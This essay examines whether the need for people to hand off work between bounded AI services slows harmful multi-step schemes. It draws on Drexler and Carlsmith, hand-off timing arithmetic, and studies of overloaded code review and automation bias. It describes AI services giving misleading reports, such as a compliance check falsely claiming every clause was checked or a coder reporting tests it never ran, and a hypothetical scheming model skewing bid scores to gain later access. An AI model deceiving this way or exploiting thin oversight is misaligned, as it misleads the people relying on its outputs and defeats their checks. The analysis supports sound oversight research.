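# Whether the need for people to link AI services slows or constrains harmful schemes

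## What is the human composition bottleneck?

The human composition bottleneck is the limit that arises when several AI systems each do one bounded task and a person has to carry the result of each task to the next. The idea comes from a disagreement about what form advanced AI will take. Much of the early writing on AI risk pictured a single system with general abilities and long-range goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that translate, design, plan, test and write software on request, and that together cover whatever a single general system could do. If AI capabilities are divided among services in this way, a harmful project with many steps needs someone or something to link them. People who do the linking might slow the project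 down, decline to help, or notice what is going on. Whether they do any of this in practice is open to dispute, because software can also link services, and because people who pass work along often don't look at it closely.

### Services, episodes and hand-offs

An AI service delivers a bounded result for one task. Drexler describes services as tasks that a system performs for a client, and says that developers typically optimise them to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has returned the text in another language. The system may draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology to get a sentence right, but the job isn't concerned with anything that happens after the translation is delivered. An episode is one such run, from request to output. A service is episodic if its goal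 doesn't extend beyond the end of the run.

The boundedness matters to Drexler because of an argument in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds for goals that concern an indefinite future. A system whose whole goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing from staying switched on afterwards, and putting effort into acquiring resources would only slow the translation.

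Suppose a purchasing office uses ten service calls to buy equipment. The first call forecasts what the organisation will need and the second writes a specification. The others find suppliers, draft the invitation to bid, score the bids, vet the winning firm, draft the contract, check it for compliance, match the invoice to the delivery and schedule the payment. Composition is the linking of these outputs so that the calls together do something that none does alone, which here is buying the equipment. Each point at which one service's output becomes the next service's input is a hand-off, so ten calls in a row have nine hand-offs. If a clerk handles each one, for example by pasting the supplier list into the next request, the office has a human composition bottleneck. If a script replaces the clerks, the office has an automated pipeline. The operator is whoever chooses the services, links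 them and runs them, in this case the purchasing manager.

The definition of a service doesn't require people to link services together. Drexler expects high-level services to work by calling lower-level ones, and he expects some services to do nothing but coordinate others. In his sketch of an engineering design system, a person describes what they want to a conversational front end, which turns it into a rough concept. A second layer turns the concept into a formal specification, and a core loop generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The person doesn't carry files between the layers. The human step is therefore an additional assumption about how operators will use services, and it needs its own defence.

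### Goals that outlast the episode

A bounded task does not prove that a model's goal is bounded. Carlsmith (2023) shows why in his account of episodes in *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether models might behave well in training as a way to gain power later.

Carlsmith calls a period of time the incentivized episode if, roughly, training does not penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens after it. He distinguishes this from the intuitive episode, which is whatever natural-looking unit developers have chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two can differ. For example, suppose an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. In tests that Carlsmith credits to Krueger and colleagues, simple policy-gradient training, a basic method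 of reinforcement learning, does teach agents to take the 1. That result depends on whether the training method lets tomorrow's reward influence today's behaviour, not on what the developer calls an episode.

One run of a purchasing service is an episode in yet another sense, that of a single use. The compliance check may take ninety seconds, while the model that performs it may have been trained with rewards that arrived after hours of work.

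Another, more worrying gap is that training that looks only at a short stretch of time can still produce a model whose goal extends beyond it. Carlsmith describes a model that developers reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. "Maximise coins in the next ten minutes" and "maximise coins over all time" may earn the same reward, in which case the reward does not favour the short goal. He distinguishes between a model that seeks reward on the episode and one he calls a schemer, which performs well in training so that it or other AI systems will have power later. If no takeover could succeed for at least six months, a schemer would have a motive to prepare for one, but a reward-seeker with a shorter episode would not.

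Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent, which he presents as a rough personal judgement. His estimate is for a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human and aware of its own situation, that developers train by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks may lower the risk, which is a point in favour of services. His term "schemer" is much narrower than "scheme" as it applies to the bottleneck, which covers any harmful result that takes many linked steps, whether or not an operator or AI system intends it.

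### Deception inside an episode

A service whose goals end with the episode can still deceive people during it. Suppose human reviewers graded the compliance service during training and gave higher marks to reports without gaps. If the service later receives a contract with an annex it can't open, the output most like those that earned high marks is a report saying that it checked every clause and found none in breach. That report is false, even though the service has no plan for next month and no preference about who wins the contract. This is episodic deception, misleading output that serves the service's success within the current episode. Another example is a coding service that reports passing a test it never ran. Carlsmith compares such models to an engineer who works to get a good performance review rather than to make good widgets.

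The mechanism is clearest in Drexler's discussion of a service that advises a client. If its developers optimise it for results in the world, it does better when the client follows its advice, so optimisation favours understating the costs and risks. Suppose supplier A is worth 100 to the client, who will accept an honest write-up of it with probability 0.4. Supplier B is worth 60, and the client will accept it with probability 0.9 if the write-up plays down B's late deliveries. The expected results are 40 for A and 54 for B, so optimisation favours the slanted write-up. Drexler's remedy is to optimise for results *on condition that* the client accepts. The probability of acceptance then drops out, the comparison is 100 against 60, and slanting the text gains nothing.

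The remedy is good where it applies, but it needs a measure of results that doesn't depend on the client's opinion. For a contract summary or a compliance report, the only available score may be whether a reviewer liked it, in which case systems would again be judged on appeal. Drexler himself expects competition to favour systems whose messages please their readers, whether or not the advice is good.

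Carlsmith contrasts software polished to impress a non-technical supervisor with software built to embezzle from the company. A weak supervisor may miss the faults in both, but the damage differs because only the embezzling program has bugs placed to move money. The polished program's bugs are wherever they were easy to hide. Episodic deception is like the polished program. The false compliance report serves no purpose after the episode, but the clerk still carries it to the next service, which treats it as true.

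The length of the episode also matters. A model whose goal ends with the episode can still hide its aims from people who might shut it down partway through, and Carlsmith warns that over a long episode this comes to resemble long-range scheming. If an office gives one system the entire purchase, from forecast to payment, as a single three-month task, that system is no longer a bounded service in any meaningful sense.

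### The claim under test

The case for the bottleneck can be set out in four steps:

1. No service has a goal that reaches beyond its own episode.
2. A long scheme takes steps in many episodes.
3. So something other than the services' own goals must link the steps.
4. Where a person does the linking, each hand-off adds delay, friction and a check.

If all four hold, human hand-offs slow long schemes and stop some of them.

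Step 1 is about a service's goals, not the length of its plans. A planning service can spend an hour writing a plan that covers two years, and its goal ends when it delivers the document. A second service can read the document, carry out the next step, and stop. Neither has a goal left after its run, yet running the pair repeatedly works through the two-year plan. The document persists between runs, as does whatever keeps feeding it back in. Step 3 still holds because something must do the feeding, but a few lines of code can be enough. If a clerk does it instead, the clerk can at least read the plan.

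General-purpose models have further weakened step 1. Drexler expected services of different kinds to run as largely distinct systems, as different from one another as a theorem prover and a program for aircraft design. An office can now send all ten purchasing requests to one large language model and get ten usable answers. With tools and a file for its notes, the same model can also choose which request comes next. A service is now more a way of using a program than a separate program, and it consists of a request, a limit on time and tools, and an end. The operator's settings define that boundary, and an operator in a hurry can change them. Because one model produces all ten answers, it may miss the same problem when it scores the bids and again when it checks the contract. Drexler's own case against collusion between AI systems relies on variety in their histories, information and roles,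 and he lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. Using one model in ten roles removes much of that variety, and if the model did have a goal that outlasted the episode, all ten calls would share it.

### Delay, friction and check

Delay is the time a hand-off takes because the clerk is at lunch or has forty other files. Friction is the wages, effort and, above all, willing people that the hand-off requires. The check is the chance that the person notices something wrong and refuses to pass it on. A single clerk can supply all three at once, so they are easy to confuse. But delay is measured in hours, friction in money and willing people, and the check as a probability, and any of them can fail while the others still work.

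A clerk who forwards every file the next morning without opening it adds a day of delay but no check. A clerk who reads each bid score as it appears and has the authority to stop the purchase may add only two minutes of delay and still provide a good check. A corrupt manager who needs nine accomplices faces a lot of friction, since all nine must agree and then keep quiet, but once they have agreed they will check nothing and can work through the night. A clerk who sees the problem but has no power to refuse, or fears losing the job, usually can't stop the scheme. Delay alone doesn't stop it either, but it helps when somebody uses the time to look at what is happening.

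How much the need for human linking constrains a scheme depends on where the scheme comes from. It may come from a willing operator, and Drexler counts the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his model. For example, a manager who wants contracts for a cousin's firm can ask for a specification that only that firm meets and a supplier search within a radius that favors it. Each request looks ordinary, and each service does its bounded job. The manager supplies the long-range goal. If the manager also does the hand-offs between services, the scheme still takes time and effort, but nobody independent checks it at those points.

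A scheme may also come from an AI system. Drexler grants that people could combine services into an agent of any complexity, including the unitary general systems his model was meant to make unnecessary. Carlsmith's schemer would not have to be assembled this way. It would only take a model that handles one or more of the calls and has a goal that lasts beyond them. In the purchasing office, such a model might score bids to favour a supplier whose software would later give it wider access. The clerks in this case are not accomplices, and as long as the calls have no other connection, anything one call contributes to the next has to pass through text that a clerk handles and could check.

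Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. Drexler warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that no one designed. Even without such behaviour, an overly high forecast, an incomplete supplier search and a false compliance report can together lead to a ruinous contract. The need to find willing people does little to prevent such outcomes, because there is no plan that requires recruits.

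### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler does not count on people to slow things down. His report addresses the worry that developers in a race will cut people out of AI research to gain speed, and lose safety as a result. He distinguishes three ways people can be involved in research. In participation, they act inside the process, where they may delay it. In guidance, they set its objectives and assess its results. In monitoring, they watch such things as its flows of information, its use of resources and the abilities of the components it produces, so that they can intervene if something looks unsafe. He argues that guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the fast loop in which AI tools improve other AI tools, so developers can take people out of the loop and keep the oversight. He treats participation as optional, but welcome where it contributes something.

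Drexler confines his argument to basic research on algorithms, training methods and development tools, whose products need not act on the world directly. He says that applications that do act on the world raise different concerns, and he leaves them out of the discussion. A purchasing office is one such application. So Drexler's report describes the services that the bottleneck argument starts from, but neither makes nor refutes that argument.

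His distinction is still useful in the office. The clerks participate, a finance director who sets the purchasing policy and reviews the year's spending gives guidance, and an auditor who reads the logs monitors. Whether organisations will remove the clerks is disputed, but if they do, the clerks' delay and friction will go too, because both come from participation. An auditor with access to the logs and the power to freeze a payment could still supply the check from outside the chain, provided that she looks in time. If the ten calls now finish in four minutes and she reads the logs on Fridays, the money will have left before she can freeze the payment.

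## How much time does a human hand-off add?

For a single chain, the delay that people add is a simple sum. Suppose every step has to wait for the one before it. If S is the total time the services take and H is the total time the hand-offs take, the chain takes

T = S + H

Now suppose better models make every service k times faster while the clerks work as before. The chain takes S/k + H, so the speed-up is

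(S + H) / (S/k + H)

As k grows, S/k shrinks towards zero but H stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed (S + H)/H. If p is the share of the original time that went to the services, the same limit is 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that could only partly run on many processors at once. In the purchasing office, the clerks' work is the part that doesn't speed up.

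### The purchasing office by the clock

Suppose each of the ten service calls takes 6 minutes and each hand-off takes 30. The clerk makes nine hand-offs between the calls and a tenth hand-off to give the bank the finished payment schedule. One purchase then takes 60 + 300 = 360 minutes. The services account for a sixth of that, so even instant services would make the purchase only 1.2 times as fast.

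| Arrangement | Services (minutes) | People (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk at every hand-off | 60 | 300 | 360 | 1 |
| The same, with services ten times faster | 6 | 300 | 306 | 1.18 |
| Script at every hand-off | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Script, with one human review at the end | 60 | 30 | 90 | 4 |
| Script, one review, services ten times faster | 6 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

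Making the services ten times faster saves the office 54 minutes per purchase, while replacing the clerks with a few lines of code saves 300. The faster services also raise the clerks' share of the total time from 83 percent to 98 percent. Removing the clerks makes a purchase six times as fast when each service takes 6 minutes, and 51 times as fast when each takes 36 seconds. Faster AI therefore makes the human step a tighter constraint for as long as it remains, and gives the operator more reason to remove it.

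With only one review at the end, the office may have to repeat every call because one failed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, defines an "AI chain" as a run of steps that AI carries out while a worker verifies only the last output. The worker spends less time, but the attempt is more likely to fail because every step has to go right. If each call in the purchasing office succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only 60 percent of the time. If the reviewer catches every failure and the office then reruns the whole chain, a successful purchase takes about 150 minutes on average. If clerks instead catch each failure at the next hand-off, the office repeats only that call and that hand-off, and the average is about 379 minutes. The single review is faster on average unless the success rate per call drops below about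 86 percent. An office with reasonably reliable services therefore has little reason to keep the clerks if its aim is speed.

The final reviewer also sees less. If the manager from the earlier example has had the specification written to suit a cousin's firm, the payment schedule at the end of the chain will look normal.

### A clerk's day

A 30-minute hand-off rarely involves 30 minutes of work. Suppose the clerk spends 3 minutes on each file, and the file sits in a tray for the other 27. The wait depends on how busy the clerk is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, files arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3 minutes. Files then wait an average of 3 minutes if the clerk is busy half the time, 27 minutes at 90 percent, and 57 minutes at 95 percent. In a 480-minute working day, the increase from 90 to 95 percent takes only eight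 more files.

If hand-offs need more than 100 percent of the clerk's available time, the queue keeps growing. At 3 minutes each, the clerk can handle 160 hand-offs a day, which is enough for 16 purchases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, gives the general condition as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the number of outputs (V) times the time needed to review one properly (L) must not exceed the reviewers' available time (C). Training and hiring raise C, but the paper assumes that AI can raise V faster.

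If cheap AI services bring the office 32 purchases a day, the clerk faces 320 hand-offs, twice as many as there is time for at 3 minutes each. The clerk could keep to 3 minutes, but 160 files would be left over every evening, and after a week the backlog would be five days' work. Spending 90 seconds on each file or letting half through unread would avoid the backlog but weaken the check. A second clerk would allow 3 minutes for every file, for a second salary.

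There is some evidence from patent offices that reviewers make worse decisions when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. Patent examiners are trained specialists whose whole job is to check, so a purchasing clerk with 90 seconds probably does no better.

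### Batches and parallel chains

Amdahl's limit applies to how long one purchase takes. An office that makes hundreds of purchases may care more about how many it finishes in a day, and that number is less tightly limited.

Batching is the simplest way to raise the office's daily capacity. If a clerk reads ten similar supplier lists in one sitting and needs 12 minutes per list instead of 30, capacity rises from 160 hand-offs a day to 400. Each list has to wait until the batch is full, so an individual purchase may take longer even though the office handles more purchases a day.

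Running chains side by side helps more. While one file waits for the clerk, services can work on fifteen others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to human effort in AI-assisted work, treating AI agents as the processors and the parts of a task that need new human judgement as the serial part. It also cites John Gustafson's 1988 counterargument that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems rather than just finish the old ones sooner. The purchasing office would need 5,760 minutes, or twelve working days, to make sixteen purchases one after the other. Side by side, the purchases need 480 minutes of the clerk's attention and can be finished in little more than a day.

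A manager who splits one large corrupt contract into sixteen small ones can run them in parallel, so the hand-offs delay the scheme by roughly as much as they would delay one contract. If each contract depends on the one before, as when a supplier must win a small contract to qualify for a large one, the delays add up. In most real chains, some steps can run in parallel and others can't. Even in a single purchase, vetting the winning firm and drafting its contract both need only the result of the bidding, so the office could do them at the same time and save 36 minutes.

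### What happened when the volume went up

The best field evidence on an overloaded human step comes from software companies. A developer proposes a change to a program by opening a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges the change into the shared code. This review is a hand-off that includes a check, and AI coding tools have greatly increased the number of changes waiting for it.

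*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers began using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in those months as the control. In their preferred estimate, AI increased output by a factor of about 1.46, and they attribute the rest of the rise to company-wide trends. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

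The company's total volume of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose only by half. All the responses open to the purchasing clerk then showed up at once:

- The queue grew. At the peak in 2025, one change in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. Among changes that got a written human comment, one in ten took longer than about 114 hours.
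- Review got thinner. The share of pull requests with a human-written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while silent approvals held at around half.
- More changes skipped human review altogether. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Automated AI review went from about 19 to 84 percent.

The overall delay then came down again in 2026 because the company sent more of its changes around careful human review. Reviewers had not caught up, and the slow end of the commented changes still ran to about 73 hours, compared with 63 hours before the surge. This weakens any argument that treats human delay as a constant, since the overall delay stayed long only until the company found a way around it.

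Nothing visibly went wrong as a result. The share of changes that were later reverted (undone) declined slightly, and the share that were merged fell from 91 to 85 percent. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The measures are even weaker evidence about harmful schemes. Developers revert a change because someone noticed a problem, so a well-hidden back door would count as a success in these figures. The developers were also employees trying to meet a company target. The study shows how volume affects human review, but does not estimate how many harmful changes the lost reviews would have caught.

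It is also one company, and an enthusiastic one that set no limit on spending for AI tools. But the pattern appears elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For pull requests that people wrote alone, the study found the opposite, which is what one would want from a check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that code volume was rising while human reviewers left fewer comments per line, and far fewer for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. They argue that volume alone could overwhelm human oversight well before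 AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that code review has already become a new bottleneck inside the company. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Citing Amdahl's law, it says that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates in retrospect that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These figures all come from Anthropic,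 but they at least show that a leading developer regards human review as the slow step and has responded in part by handing some of the reviewing to AI.

### From written code to released software

If human steps slow a chain, a large gain at the start should shrink by the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* on more than 100,000 developers on the software-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (small sets of saved changes) by 180 percent. The tools raised the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 percent and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

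Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human work, and at values of 1 or more, AI output could grow without limit and carry final output with it. In their model, if AI output at one stage becomes unlimited while human effort at the next stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by at most a factor of

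(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 percent. When σ = 0.5, the ceiling equals Amdahl's 1/(1 − θ). When σ = 0.25 and θ is one half, the ceiling is 1.26, compared with 2 under Amdahl's formula. Taken at face value, this result means that the human stages in software hold back output even more than the simple sum of times suggests.

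The study does not isolate the time that hand-offs take. Releases may lag because review is slow or because much of the new code didn't merit a release. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. Their data can't show whether the apps were poor or users were slow to find them. A harmful scheme may not need the stages where the gain disappears. For example, someone who writes an attack program for personal use doesn't need a colleague's approval, a version number or customers.

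### When the person does more than pass things on

A human step can also change the work that passes through it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial at Yale University with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did professional tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average, either alone or with one of thirteen language models. Experienced peers graded the results out of seven. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, but the quality of the assisted work did not improve with better models. On analytical and writing tasks that needed no outside tools, people working alone averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. The strongest models working alone scored above 6.

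Participants improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong ones worse, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Most of those with the best models would probably have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. For an honest operator, then, the human step can reduce quality as well as add time, which strengthens the case for removing it.

The trial can't show that people would hold back a harmful project in the same way, by making its outputs worse. Participants worked with a chatbot and wrote their own submissions. They didn't pass a finished output to another service or decide whether to approve one, and their tasks were short and legitimate. Grades for consulting reports also don't measure how often a person notices a bad output and stops it.

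### What the extra hours are for

The clerks in the purchasing office add five hours to each purchase, and how much this delay helps expose a corrupt one depends on how often the auditor reads the logs. A purchase takes 360 minutes if clerks carry the files and 60 if a script does. If the auditor reads the logs once in a working week of 2,400 minutes, a corrupt purchase that starts at a random moment has a 15 percent chance of still being under way when she looks if clerks handle it, and a 2.5 percent chance if a script does. If she reads the logs every day, the figures are 75 and 12.5 percent. If she reads them every hour, she will always see even the scripted purchase before the money leaves. An office can therefore make up for less frequent checks by slowing the chain down, or for a faster chain by checking more often. The clerks' delay helps most when the auditor looks rarely, though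 it doesn't help if she never looks. These percentages are upper limits on detection, since she also has to recognise the purchase as corrupt.

A delay can also give people time to act on new information. If the morning's forecast was far too high and new sales figures come in at noon, a purchase that passes through clerks won't have reached the contract stage yet, so the purchasing manager can still correct the order. A manager who started something dishonest might also reconsider before the purchase goes through, though five hours is not much time to do so.

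Sometimes people outside the chain need the time that hand-offs add. Anthropic makes a similar argument for slowing AI development as a whole, which would give institutions and safety research time to catch up. It also warns that if only the careful developers slow down, the least cautious ones could catch up and leave everyone less safe. Keeping clerks presents the same problem, because an office that does so doesn't slow a fraudster who runs a script. In computer security, Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the hard part of defence is now patching flaws quickly enough rather than finding them. If a patch takes two weeks, an attacker who loses five hours to manual hand-offs can still exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

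## Do people notice what is wrong with an output before passing it on?

A file that a clerk opens before passing it on may contain a false output, such as a compliance report on a contract whose annex the service couldn't open. The clerk has to compare the output with the facts to notice the error. An output may also be accurate and ordinary, but harmful in combination with others. The clerk can notice that only by seeing enough of the pieces together, which someone who handles a single hand-off never does.

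### Who can see the whole?

Suppose managers rig one purchase in 1,000. Four signs tend to go with rigging: a very narrow specification, a short list of suppliers, a tight deadline for bids and a single bidder. Each sign appears in 80 percent of rigged purchases and 10 percent of honest ones. A clerk who sees only the narrow specification should put the chance of rigging at 0.8 percent. If she refused every such file, she would stop about 125 honest purchases for each rigged one. Someone who sees all four signs should put the chance at about 80 percent if the signs occur independently. They probably don't, since highly specialised equipment can produce all four in an honest purchase, so the true figure is lower, though still far above 0.8 percent.

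A single composer, who carries out every hand-off in a purchase, can see all four signs, but a clerk who only carries the specification to the supplier search can see just one, however carefully she reads. Even a composer sees only part of the purchase if a manager splits one large contract into sixteen and gives them to different people.

A single text can mislead in a similar way. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that an AI-written analysis can omit or overemphasise relevant evidence, so that "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". They write about policing, where an incident summary seems like a clerical convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The officer who approved the summary may not have known that anyone would use it that way.

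Relins and Birks offer an argument but no measurements. Most experiments have put the fault inside a single answer, command or report, so they measure how often people catch a false or dangerous output. There is very little direct evidence on how often people recognise that harmless-looking parts form a harmful whole.

### What are ten reviews worth?

Suppose a fault shows at n hand-offs, and at each one the clerk notices it with probability d, independently of the other clerks. The chance that at least one of them notices is

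1 − (1 − d)^n

A purchase has ten hand-offs, including the last one to the bank. If clerks have a 30 percent chance of noticing a fault at each hand-off, they will catch it 97 percent of the time, but if the chance is 2 percent, they will catch it only 18 percent of the time.

| Chance of noticing at each hand-off | Fault shows at one hand-off | Fault shows at three | Fault shows at all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
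| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 14% | 14% | 36% | 78% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

The last column overstates the chance of detection, because few faults are visible at every hand-off. A forecast that is ten times too high will show up again in the specification, the bids, the contract and the invoice, so several clerks have a chance to notice it. The false compliance report is visible only at the hand-off that includes it. After that, the file contains only the word "compliant" and the next clerk has no reason to open the annex, so ten reviews are no more likely to catch the fault than one.

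The formula also assumes that clerks miss things independently. Suppose half of all faults are wrong figures, which each clerk catches 60 percent of the time, and the other half are omissions, which no clerk catches. Each clerk then catches 30 percent of faults, as in the top row of the table. But ten clerks together catch nearly all the wrong figures and none of the omissions, which is about 50 percent of all faults, not the 97 percent the formula gives. If every clerk catches the same 30 percent of faults, ten clerks together still catch only 30 percent.

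Reviewers seem to miss the same omissions, at least when they are AI systems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. Pooling different reviewers clearly helped, but more reviewers of the same sort would probably not have found those seven. People may miss other kinds of error, though a clerk checking a list of suppliers also has nothing to look at when one is missing.

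If one clerk carries out all ten hand-offs, she can see the whole purchase, but her reviews aren't independent, because whatever made her miss the inflated forecast in the morning may well make her miss the same number in the contract. Reviews by ten different clerks are more independent, but each clerk sees only a small part of the purchase.

Clerks also stop honest purchases by mistake. If ten clerks check each purchase and each independently stops 5 percent of the honest ones, together they will stop about 40 percent of them. With one rigged purchase in 1,000, that is more than 400 false alarms for each real one, even if the clerks almost always catch the rigged purchase. They probably wouldn't stay alert for long.

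### How often do people catch a faulty output?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured something close to it with seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, held in a university laboratory, a third of the 359 participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot that gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80 percent of the time. People working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71 percent right where it was accurate and 32 percent where it was faulty, and they were more confident than people working alone.

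Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their own intuition and reasoning. A clerk may be able to catch more faulty answers than the 20 percent rejection rate suggests. The chatbot gave the wrong answers that people are already inclined to give to these puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The participants were also trying to solve a puzzle, not inspecting someone else's solution.

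People rejected faulty advice more often when they were paid for right answers and given immediate feedback, but still less than half the time. In another of the experiments, held online with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. A purchasing clerk is unlikely to get such quick feedback, since the problems with a bad contract may take a year to appear.

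Shaw and Nave also tested a 30-second limit per puzzle. People followed faulty advice about as often with the limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent), but those who rejected the advice were more likely to give a wrong answer of their own when under time pressure. These wrong answers matter less at a hand-off, where the clerk only has to refuse the output, not produce a better one.

AI advice seems to make people less willing to decline to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible shortcut. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared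 with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI. In an experiment that also measured accuracy and confidence, AI access cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

When the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, people consulted the AI less and answered more accurately. The effect on how often they declined to answer was modest. With a reminder of the stakes before every question, the share of people with AI access who declined rose from 2 to 8 percent, while people without AI declined 41 percent of the time under the same stakes. The result was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, which is closer to a clerk's position. Answering film trivia for 10 cents is very different from handling a contract, and most AI services are right far more often than this one was.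 But a clerk who can't tell whether a compliance report is true faces the same choice between going along with it and saying they can't tell.

People do better when checking is the whole task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to judge whether the finished answers of an AI agent that looks things up on the web were correct. The participants had the agent's full record and a summary. They recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when it was a text with citations, and 65 percent when it was a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They took between five and nine minutes on average, while the purchasing clerk has three minutes per file.

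People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier study by the same team, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." So a person who notices something odd won't necessarily stop it. In a third study, a redesigned display helped another twelve people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Because each study had twelve people and each format had different questions, the percentages are rough, and the ranking of the three formats could be partly luck.

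Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asks for permission before it runs a command, and once in each session it asked to run a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, was comparing the testers with an automated check that it was about to make the default. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

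If the chance of catching a fault is 14 percent at each hand-off, ten independent reviews would catch a fault visible at all of them 78 percent of the time. At 5 percent, they would catch it 40 percent of the time. But the same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the reviews are independent. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. If its misses were unrelated to the testers' misses, the testers should have caught about 16 of them, but they caught 6, so the human review added even less to the automated one than its low detection rate would suggest. Perhaps some commands looked more innocent than others to both people and software.

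### What do approval rates show?

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. These figures cover all permission requests, so they don't measure how often users fail to detect dangerous ones.

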